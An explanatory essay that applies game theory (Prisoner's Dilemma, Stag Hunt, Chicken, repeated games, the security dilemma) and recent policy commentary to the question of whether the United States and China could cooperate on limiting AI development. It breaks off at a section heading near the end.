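# Whether incentives can bring the United States and China to cooperate on AI development

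## The question and the tools of game theory

Cooperation between the United States and China on artificial intelligence (AI) covers any arrangement by which the two governments limit or jointly manage AI's dangers, from an emergency phone line to a treaty that stops its development. These two states matter most because their companies are, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, far and away the world leaders in frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Whether they could agree on anything substantial depends partly on their incentives, meaning what each gains by holding back or pressing ahead and how those gains change with the other's choice. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is the usual tool for analyzing such incentives.

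Many of the people who build or oversee AI call it dangerous but say they cannot slow down. In early September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported his warning and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's answer the same week: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." On 12 September the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). President Trump rejected the idea the next day, telling reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026).

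The argument predates current AI systems: in 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, opposed a six-month pause "because it will simply benefit China" (Fortune, 2023). Some people reject the premise that China would keep racing if the United States slowed down. Alvin Wang Graylin, the guest on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, considers this belief one of the biggest misunderstandings about the rivalry.

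Races between companies and races between states need different remedies. The computer scientist Stuart Russell believes that the head of every main AI company "wants to disarm" but cannot do so "unilaterally", because competitors would take the company's place and investors would oust its chief (quoted in Fortune, 2026). A government can end a race between companies with a law that binds them all at once, but no authority can bind the United States and China in the same way. Bessent's remark is in effect Washington's reason for not binding its own companies.

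The players in most of the models are therefore the two governments. Treating each as a single decision-maker is a simplification, since ministries, parties and companies inside each country have different aims. Both governments now speak publicly about AI risk. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that Trump conceded a need for some regulation, but named no rules and said that winning would itself help with the risks. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), a commentary in a state-run newspaper, argues that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent the reckless development of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and prefers going a little slower for safety to chasing quick success. A newspaper commentary doesn't commit anyone to a policy, but its publication suggests that people in China are allowed to recommend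 slower development.

### Five kinds of cooperation

"Cooperation" can mean very different things, and they ask very different amounts of a state. In rising order of cost:

1. A warning line, over which one government tells the other about an AI accident, or about an attack that the other might mistake for a deliberate one. It limits nobody's development.
2. Exchange of safety knowledge, such as test methods and technical standards. The price is that some know-how useful for building stronger systems may leak along with it.
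3. Common rules on use, for example that a human being must take any decision to fire a nuclear weapon. Each state gives up certain uses of AI and goes on building it.
4. Agreed pacing, which holds the speed of development to what safety work can keep up with. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known proposal of this kind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, stresses that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. It means giving companies adequate time to make their models safe and having outside evaluators confirm that they did.
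5. A halt to the most advanced systems, under which neither side builds beyond an agreed level.

An argument against a halt may not apply to a warning line. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he argues for pacing in the same essay, and in a note he applauds the steps that the White House took in September 2026 towards an incident hotline with China. In the interview in which he opposed a pause, Schmidt also wanted everybody to meet as soon as possible to discuss guardrails.

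In political debate, people confuse the different kinds of cooperation. Senator Bernie Sanders and a group of experts, including two Chinese academics, asked the two countries to look for common ground on safety standards and technical protocols. According to Pekingnology, a newsletter on China, Fox News reported criticism that Sanders was cosying up to Chinese officials while backing policies that could slow American AI, and a Washington Post headline called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. The complaint about speed may be fair to some of Sanders's other policies, but it has little to do with a shared testing protocol, which would not by itself slow AI development in either country.

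### Players, choices and payoffs

In a simple model of agreed pacing, each government has two choices. It can restrain, keeping development within the agreed limits, or race, developing as fast as possible. Each of the four combinations gives each government a payoff, a number representing how good that government considers the outcome. The numbers below are invented, and only their order matters for now. Each cell lists the American payoff first.

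| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player receives one of four payoffs: R (3), the reward for mutual restraint; T (5), the temptation to race while the other restrains; P (1), the result of mutual racing; or S (0), the result of restraining while the other races.

A best reply is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other does. If China restrains, the United States gets 3 by restraining and 5 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. Racing is the best reply in both cases, and China faces the same payoffs. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which each is a best reply to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone. The table has exactly one equilibrium, in which both race and get 1, although each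 would get 3 if both restrained. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S (here, 5 > 3 > 1 > 0). In the arms example, two states ban a weapon, but each would rather build it in secret, whatever the other does.

Bessent's sentence covers only the half of this table in which China does not pause. In that case, racing is America's best reply, since a payoff of 1 beats 0. America's best reply if China would pause determines whether the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma or a much more hopeful one.

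If T falls from 5 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, racing is still the best reply to racing, but restraint becomes the best reply to restraint, so the game has two equilibria instead of one. This is the Stag Hunt, in which R > T ≥ P > S. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any of them can leave to chase a rabbit alone. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) describes an arms version in which every state likes general disarmament best, then being armed while others are not, then an arms race, and finally being disarmed while others are armed.

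Two governments can agree on the best outcome and still fail to reach it. With the new numbers, a government should restrain only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If restraining alone would be a disaster, with S at −9 instead of 0, the required confidence rises to about 91%. Jervis makes the same point with a starving hunter, who is likely to go after the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions.

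Babic and Wong (2026) argue in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that competition over AI resembles a Stag Hunt. They reason that one country's use of an AI model doesn't prevent another from using it, and that both would benefit from trade and from avoiding dangerous mistakes. That seems right for much ordinary commerce in AI. But the game depends on how the two governments rank the outcomes, and a president who believes that whoever wins AI wins everything may well prefer a lone lead to anything the two countries could share.

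Jervis gives an example of how easily planners can overlook one of the four outcomes. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages might cancel out and Britain would merely have spent the money. The memorandum therefore favoured building. It never mentioned the case in which neither side built, which would have left the balance unchanged and saved both sides the expense. With that case included, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if a lone railway was worth its cost to each side, and a Stag Hunt if it was not.

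In Chicken the worst outcome is mutual racing. With T back at 5, S at 0 and P lowered to −5, the order is T > R > S > P. In each equilibrium, one player races and the other gives way. Babic and Wong illustrate the game with the cliff race in the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which the driver who swerves first loses and both die if neither swerves. The arms example is a nuclear crisis in which each side wants the other to back down but would rather back down itself than fight. Jervis points out that rising costs of conflict can turn other games into Chicken, and that players then try to convince each other that they will not yield. Shared fear of the worst outcome can therefore produce bluffing as well as restraint.

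### When the game repeats

States seldom meet only once. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a government can restrain for as long as the other does and threaten to race for ever after the first breach. Whether the threat works depends on the discount factor, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a payoff in the next round is worth today. Keeping the agreement brings R in every round, a stream worth R/(1−δ). Cheating brings T once and P ever after, worth T + δP/(1−δ). Restraint holds if the stream from keeping faith is at least as large:

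R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With the numbers in the table, the threshold is (5−3)/(5−1), or 0.5. A government with a discount factor of 0.9 values keeping the agreement at 30 and breaking it at 14, so it keeps it. At 0.3 the values are about 4.3 and 5.4, so it cheats. Above the threshold, restraint is possible but not guaranteed, because two governments that each expect the other to race still have no reason to stop. A round lasts as long as the other side takes to notice a breach and respond, so slow detection lets a government that cheats collect T for longer.

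All of this assumes a later round in which to retaliate. There may not be one in a race for decisive advantage, meaning a lead in AI large enough for one state to overpower or dictate to the other. If one round of cheating brings such a lead with probability q, and the winner then collects 5 in every later round with the loser unable to respond, the threshold becomes 0.5/(1−q). It is about 0.67 when the chance of decisive victory is one in four. It reaches 1 when the chance is one in two, and then no government that discounts the future at all would refrain from cheating. Even this calculation leaves out the fear that the other side will win first.

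Jervis describes the military counterpart. When states expect wars to be quick and decisive, they are more tempted to attack, and none can safely wait for clear evidence that a rival is arming. His remedies are inspection, which gives warning, and dividing one large bargain into many small ones, so that a single breach does the victim little harm and brings the cheat little gain. A warning line and an exchange of test methods suit this approach much better than a halt, which is close to a single large bargain.

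### The security dilemma

Fear can drive a race even when neither side wants to dominate. Jervis defines the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the ways a state makes itself safer make others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy also threatened every state with a coast, colonies or overseas trade.

In his account, the dilemma depends most on how badly a state fares when it is exploited, which is S in the table. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. Americans who opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb thought their country's margin of safety was wide enough even if the Soviet Union pulled ahead, while the programme's supporters thought a Soviet lead meant almost certain catastrophe. The argument over AI is much like this one. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard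 (2026) quotes Amodei as agreeing with Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger", and reports Amodei's conclusion that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead. Anthropic calls that lead substantial in compute, the processing power behind frontier models. Within that lead, slowing down alone is bearable. Bauschard objects that Amodei never shows how a lead in models would turn into military domination, when national power also requires much else, from factories to energy.

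Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether offence has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to destroy an enemy's forces and take its territory than to protect one's own. The second is whether a state can tell its rival's defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones. If offence has the advantage and the two look alike, peaceful states must arm and act like aggressors, a situation Jervis calls doubly dangerous. If defence has the advantage but the two look alike, which he thinks fits most of history, careful states can usually find compatible policies. If offence has the advantage but the two can be told apart, peaceful states at least get a warning. If defence has the advantage and the two can be told apart, the dilemma disappears.

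Beliefs matter as much as technology here. Before 1914 Europe's leaders thought attack had a great advantage, and they armed and mobilised accordingly. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favoured defence. In Jervis's view, those leaders could have had the safest of his four worlds if they had understood the weapons they already owned.

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, is less hopeful about cases where defence has the advantage. In those cases every state, peaceful or not, acquires defensive arms, so a peaceful state has to make large concessions to prove its motives. He finds that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offence and defence are distinguishable and neither has the advantage.

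Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. A model that finds software flaws for the owner to repair can also find them for an attacker, and a data centre looks the same from outside in either case. Whether AI favours offence or defence is much less certain, but a government that believes AI can bring decisive advantage believes, in Jervis's terms, that offence wins. If Beijing believes this, it could see an American lead as a threat. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting.

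## Why many commentators expect no cooperation

Most forecasts that the United States and China will not cooperate concern agreed pacing and a halt, the two most demanding kinds of cooperation, though some pessimists oppose even an exchange of safety knowledge. The pessimists' reasoning is roughly that AI may give one state a decisive advantage, and that a state could gain this advantage in secret. No higher authority can enforce a deal between the two governments, and neither can put much trust in the other's promises. On this view, racing is the safer choice, even for a government that would prefer that nobody raced. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. Writing in June 2026, he saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI.

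### From a decisive advantage to a race

*Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is one of the most widely read versions of the argument. Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage", and he thought a safety treaty fanciful. He reasoned that any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that a few months' delay could leave it behind for good. Each side would therefore be tempted to break out of a deal and would expect the other to do the same. He wanted a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China. Much of that build-out has since happened. American companies will spend roughly $700 billion on it in 2026 alone, according to The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026).

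It is far from settled how a lead in AI would turn into power over a nuclear-armed rival. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) oppose racing but collect the main suggestions for how it could. AI might locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make possible an impenetrable missile defence, and either would cancel the enemy's nuclear deterrent. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart such efforts and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. They report that others expect spies to pass any breakthrough to the other side before it can prove decisive.

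The point about spies is awkward for Aschenbrenner, because he also wrote that American labs were handing their key secrets to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". If so, an American lead would not last long. He proposed locking down the labs, but an effective lockdown would also make it harder for each government to see the other's progress, and so make a secret lead more likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is already hard to count. Assessments of what it can do are also imprecise and often wrong, so a government may not be able to tell whether it is ahead.

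Commentators can expect no cooperation even if the situation is a Stag Hunt rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the earlier Stag Hunt where restraining alone was a disaster, restraint made sense only if a country was at least about 91% confident that the other would show restraint too, and few people in Washington are nearly that confident about Beijing.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends the reasoning to governments that expect to lose by racing. In its model, each government compares the value of leading, L, with the value of following, F. Both race whenever L is greater than F, even if L is below zero. If, for illustration, leading is worth −2 and following −6, each government races towards a result it expects to be bad, because following would be worse. The paper calls this range of cases the "suicide region" and concludes that voluntary pauses are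 unlikely to work, because a promise doesn't change L or F. That seems right for a bare promise, but an agreement with inspections and penalties would lower the value of leading.

### Relative gains

Realist scholars of international relations expected such difficulties long before AI. They start from anarchy, by which they mean the absence of any authority above states. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco argued that more hopeful scholars had misunderstood how anarchy makes states unwilling to cooperate. Those scholars worried mainly about cheating, but Grieco argued that a state may also refuse a deal that nobody would break if the other side stands to gain more from it. His reason, quoted in an Open University course on China and the United States, was that states "are acutely sensitive to any erosion of their relative capabilities", on which their security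 depends. Kenneth Waltz, quoted in the same course, held that even large gains for both sides do not bring cooperation while each fears what the other will do with its new strength. John Mearsheimer's *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) names both relative gains and cheating as obstacles. He later argued that great powers can never be sure of one another's intentions and so try to gain power at one another's expense.

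Concern for relative gains can turn a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the Stag Hunt has payoffs of 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone, and each government adds to its own payoff k times its lead over the other (its payoff minus the other's). Mutual restraint is still worth 3, because neither government leads. Racing alone is worth 2 + 2k, which exceeds 3 once k is above 0.5. At k = 1, the payoffs are 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual racing and −2 for restraining alone, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A government that cares only about its lead values both mutual restraint and mutual racing at zero, so it has no reason to want an agreement.

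Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, finds that relative gains impede cooperation between two states. They matter much less if the game was not already a Prisoner's Dilemma, and less still when there are more than two competitors. The calculation above fits the first qualification, since the game remains a Stag Hunt when k is below 0.5. The second hardly applies, because frontier AI is very nearly a contest between two states.

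How much relative gains matter also depends on what the two governments would be agreeing to. A warning line hardly affects either country's rank, whereas agreed pacing tends to preserve the current ranking, which suits the leader better than the follower. Beijing is aware of this. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg column, reports a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise.

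### Beijing's record

The premise that China can't be trusted to keep its commitments rests on past cases. Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, collected several in Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete* (2024). They opposed the Biden administration's interest in working with China on AI safety, a much less demanding form of cooperation than a treaty on AI development.

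In 2006 Beijing signed a technology agreement that made a reactor from the American company Westinghouse central to China's nuclear energy programme. Over the next decade, commentators write, entities tied to the Chinese government stole the company's technical and design data, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. Beijing has repeatedly said that it complies with the United Nations sanctions on North Korea, some of which it voted for, but in 2022 the G7, the European Union and three other countries asked it, without success, to stop helping banned petroleum products reach North Korea. China has also made many climate pledges while starting up and building a record number of coal plants. In the first, most critical stages of the COVID-19 pandemic, it refused to share important information about the virus.

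These cases differ in how much they show about whether China would keep an AI agreement. Building a coal plant in 2023 fits poorly with China's main climate promise, that its emissions will peak before 2030, but does not break it. The Westinghouse affair is a good reason to be careful about sharing technical knowledge with Chinese partners, but it is weaker evidence about whether Beijing would keep to a limit on its own AI development. North Korea is the closest parallel to an AI agreement, because Beijing had voted for a binding security measure.

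De la Bruyère and Picarsic predict that Beijing will pretend to cooperate in exchange for easier access to American technology and data. They expect it to then sign agreements that make American AI less competitive, breach them, and demand further concessions in return for future compliance. They conclude that cooperation "should be earned, not assumed". Thorbecke accepts much of their premise but rejects this conclusion. She calls trust unrealistic, but would consider talks successful if each side could see enough of the other's fears, and what it is doing about them, to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness.

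### RAND's model of a race to AGI

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND turned the debate into a formal game. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks.

Two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline and an accelerated strategy. Accelerating means going faster by giving less priority to reducing risks. In the terms used so far, the choice is between restraining and racing, but restraint here is much milder than a pause. Both countries keep working towards AGI, and the model assumes that exactly one of them will get there first. The payoffs have four ingredients:

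- A is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other country, which can still adopt the technology afterwards. Both A and B are positive.
- x is the chance that a country which restrains comes first when its rival races. It is less than one half. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance.
- c is a cost that both countries bear if either of them races. It covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

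The table shows one country's expected payoffs. Its rival faces the same ones.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Race** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If a country's rival races, both countries bear the danger c whatever the country does. Racing then improves its chance of coming first, a gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B), without adding to the danger. If the rival restrains, racing brings the same gain but also creates the danger c for both countries. If the gain is larger than c, racing is the best reply to either choice and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the gain is smaller than c, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and both countries prefer mutual restraint. Abraham and colleagues call this second case a coordination game, and with these payoffs it is a Stag Hunt.

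Invented numbers can illustrate the switch. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, the gain from racing is 0.25 × 80, or 20. When c is 10, a country gets 70 if it races alone, 60 if both show restraint, 50 if both race and 30 if it alone shows restraint. These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. When c is 30, a country still gets 60 if both show restraint, but only 50 if it races alone, 30 if both race and 10 if it alone shows restraint.

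*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) says the model bridges two schools of thought, one that sees a Prisoner's Dilemma and one that sees a problem of trust. Abraham and colleagues put no figures on A, B, x or c, so their result is a condition and does not by itself predict a race. Someone who believes in decisive advantage would make A very large and B very small. Someone who expects the winner to dictate to the loser would put B below zero, which would widen the gap between winning and losing even further, but the model does not allow negative values of B.

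They also describe a version played over many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the two countries collect smaller returns from ordinary progress in AI. Call these returns C if both restrain, D if both race, and F for a country that races alone. If each country must pick one strategy and stick to it until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

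Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, when the danger is large, and when careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime than racing alone. A pessimist will doubt that the last condition holds.

The threat of retaliation can offset the gain from breaking an agreement. Suppose that after one breach both countries race until AGI arrives, and that c is 10, C is 2, D is 1 and F is 4, with the other numbers as before. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round (p = 0.9), keeping the agreement is worth 78 and breaking it about 64, so the agreement holds. If the chance is 50%, keeping it is worth 62 and breaking it slightly more, at 62.5. An agreement that holds while AGI is far off can therefore collapse as AGI gets closer. This supports the pessimists if AGI is close, but it is also a reason to negotiate early.

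Abraham and colleagues list many assumptions that might alter the game if changed. The second country might gain more from following than they assume. With the numbers above and c at 10, raising B from 20 to 70 cuts the gain from racing to 7.5 and turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Racing might also be more dangerous when both countries do it. If c is 10 when one country races but 40 when both do, mutual racing yields only 20, less than the 30 from restraining alone, and the game becomes Chicken. On the other hand, the two governments may see the danger differently. If Washington puts c at 10 and Beijing puts it at 30, Washington races whatever Beijing does, and Beijing's best reply is to race as well, so one government's low estimate of the danger is enough to prevent mutual restraint.

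They also mention other changes, such as accidents that provoke a public backlash and slow down the country that is racing, countries that move in turn, and more than two players. In every game they analyse, a country that expects its rival to race will want to race too. They therefore think countries need ways to share information and verify commitments, even where both sides would gain from restraint.

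### Mutual sabotage

A second RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), begins with a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation yields the highest combined economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, because each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. For example, using invented numbers as before, each country might grow 4% if both cooperate and 2% if both sabotage, while a lone saboteur grows 5% and its victim 1%. Concern for relative gains strengthens the incentive to sabotage, since a government that cares enough about its rank will hurt its rival even if doing so slows its own growth.

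Root then adds three complications, each of which makes competition stronger and the situation less stable. First, a breakthrough towards AGI brings destabilising "wonder weapons", which presumably make winning more valuable and losing worse. Second, the game repeats. Repetition usually encourages restraint, but not when a breach can leave its victim unable to retaliate. Third, pre-emptive strikes are possible, so a country that expects to fall behind may attack while it still can.

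It is doubtful that either government would attack the other's AI programme. Rendall and colleagues note that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that an attack might not destroy the programme, and that both countries have nuclear weapons. They find it hard to imagine either side going to war over what looks like harmless activity, but they are less confident of this if one side's leading AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. They also think a race would raise the chance of war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

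Conditions for cooperation can appear in Root's last version, which adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) and proliferation. This cooperation would support nonproliferation, which normally means keeping dangerous capabilities from others. It would require less of the two leading countries than slowing their own development. In both RAND studies, then, the pessimistic result depends on how small the governments think the shared danger is.

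### Why the forecast is so common

Formal models allow for cooperation, but many people expect none. Part of the reason is probably the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is the best-known model in game theory and has a one-shot table that anyone can check in a minute. The versions with repetition or a shared danger take longer to explain, and whether they predict cooperation depends on the conditions.

Few people in American politics, in either party, have an interest in challenging the forecast that the two countries won't cooperate. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell also wanted to beat China. At the same hearing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for regulation "that does not slow us down".

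The forecast is also useful to companies. Thorbecke observes that Silicon Valley's leaders often say China leaves them no choice, although the fiercest pressure since the release of ChatGPT seems to come from one another. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives a longer history. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that told Californians that SB 1047, a state bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and invoked it in every policy proposal, including looser copyright rules for training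 data.

Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that in 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions from the government to keep up. One of the officials came to regard this as a sales pitch. Aschenbrenner also acquired a financial interest, but only after publishing, when he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund is now said to manage over $1.5 billion.

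Yet companies draw different policy conclusions from the idea of an AI race between the United States and China. Anthropic's leaders have used it to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls such controls misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The idea has caught on partly because nearly everyone can use it to support the policies they prefer, even opposite ones.

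People also tend to read their own aims into a rival. The Transformer article says American policymakers project their own fears and dreams of AGI onto China. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk and governance, has made the fullest case for this view. His *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, calls the story of a race for global dominance largely "a fiction". He argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that almost nobody outside the West promotes the stronger versions of the story. Many of its promoters stand to benefit through investments or lighter regulation. He and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China (2025) that the race to AGI is real but is between American companies. More than a year later, Rendall and colleagues wrote more cautiously that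 China "does not yet appear bent" on racing to superintelligence.

The two countries misread each other. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, just as the American AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant pointed to the plan's opening claim that the United States was racing for "global dominance", and said it made things very difficult for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

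Finally, evidence about China's intentions is hard to get and easy to misread. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* explains that Beijing discusses policy in private, so outsiders must infer its aims from public statements and successive drafts of its rules. That requires careful reading of the documents, preferably in Chinese, which Transformer finds is often missing from the American debate. Even a single term can mislead. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide usefulness more than the end of a race.

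### The missile gap

The United States has overestimated a rival before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. By 1958 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1961. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union actually had about four operational missiles, when the United States already had dozens.

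The early estimates described what Soviet industry could build, but many readers took them for what Moscow had decided to build. Interests also played a part, as the US Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles, gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy gave much lower ones. By the time the agencies corrected the error, the United States had begun a large build-up that eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union later built a huge force of its own, partly in response. *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly argues that the story of national danger in *Situational Awareness* helps to create the dangerous world it describes.

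*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) applies the lesson of mistaken races to AI. It cites evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress before, and recommends that any government AGI project devote serious intelligence work to finding out how advanced China's AI is. The comparison has limits, because nobody can count AI capability the way satellites could count missile launchers. China's AI industry is also plainly real, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves credit Chinese companies with setting the world standard for open models, which anyone can download and adapt.

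Pessimists can also reply that a biased source may still be right. Altman's reasons for warning about China in 2017 have no bearing on what China is doing now, and a hedge fund's holdings do not refute the argument that led its founder to buy them. Advocates of cooperation have interests and loyalties too. Researchers who have built careers on international AI governance, for example, have reasons to find it feasible. The Washington Examiner's *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* accuses American opponents of data centres of repeating the message of Chinese state media, but this is guilt by association, since Beijing's repeating a claim about electricity prices does not make it false.

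Funding does not neatly separate the two camps either. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. The foundation also helped fund the centre where Abraham and colleagues built their model, and it has supported RAND, which Transformer lists among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on beating China to AGI.

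The United States has also underestimated a rival, so the missile gap does not show that rivals are usually weaker than they look. In the late 1940s, the Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949.

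## The view that shared danger makes restraint rational

Some researchers agree with the pessimists that the first country to build superintelligence might dominate the other, but still conclude that neither should race to build it. They argue that a race could ruin both countries by starting a war or producing AI that no government can control. If that danger is large enough, even a government that cares only about its own country does better under mutual restraint than by racing alone. This version of the Stag Hunt is based on shared danger, whereas Babic and Wong based theirs mainly on shared gains from trade. These researchers usually propose halting the development of superintelligence, though some also want common safety rules and joint research.

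### A worked example

The level of danger that makes restraint rational depends on how a government compares catastrophe with victory and defeat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each government values mutual restraint at 1, winning the race at 2, losing it at 0, and a catastrophe that strikes both countries at −1. The chance of catastrophe is p if one country races and q if both do. A country that races alone wins unless catastrophe comes first, and if both race, they have equal chances of winning.

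A lone racer then expects 2(1 − p) − p, or 2 − 3p, while its restrained rival expects −p. If both race, each expects (1 − q) − q, or 1 − 2q, because an even chance of 2 or 0 is worth 1. This gives two conditions for racing:

- Against a restrained rival, racing is better only if 2 − 3p is more than 1, so p must be below 1/3.
- Against a racing rival, racing is better only if 1 − 2q is more than −p, so q must be below (1 + p)/2.

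| Chance of catastrophe | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1, q = 0.2 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.6 | −0.1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| p = 0.4, q = 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.4 | Stag Hunt |
| p = 0.6, q = 0.85 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

The values stay the same throughout, so the danger alone changes the game. The RAND report by Abraham and colleagues has a Prisoner's Dilemma in its title, but in its model too, a large enough danger produces a Stag Hunt. The game can also become Chicken, for example when p is 0.2 and q is 0.7. Each country then wants to race only if the other is not racing.

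It takes much more danger to keep a government out of a race that its rival has begun. The rival has already created much of the danger, so restraint only keeps the risk at p instead of letting it rise to q. If p is 0.4, q would have to exceed 0.7 before restraint became the better choice.

The one-third threshold depends heavily on the values assigned to the outcomes. If winning is worth 4 instead of 2, racing alone is attractive until p reaches 60%. If winning is worth 2 but a government rates catastrophe at −10, perhaps because it pictures human extinction, the threshold drops to about 8%. Two governments could therefore agree on the probability of catastrophe and still disagree about whether racing alone is attractive.

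### Why a reason to race may also be a reason not to

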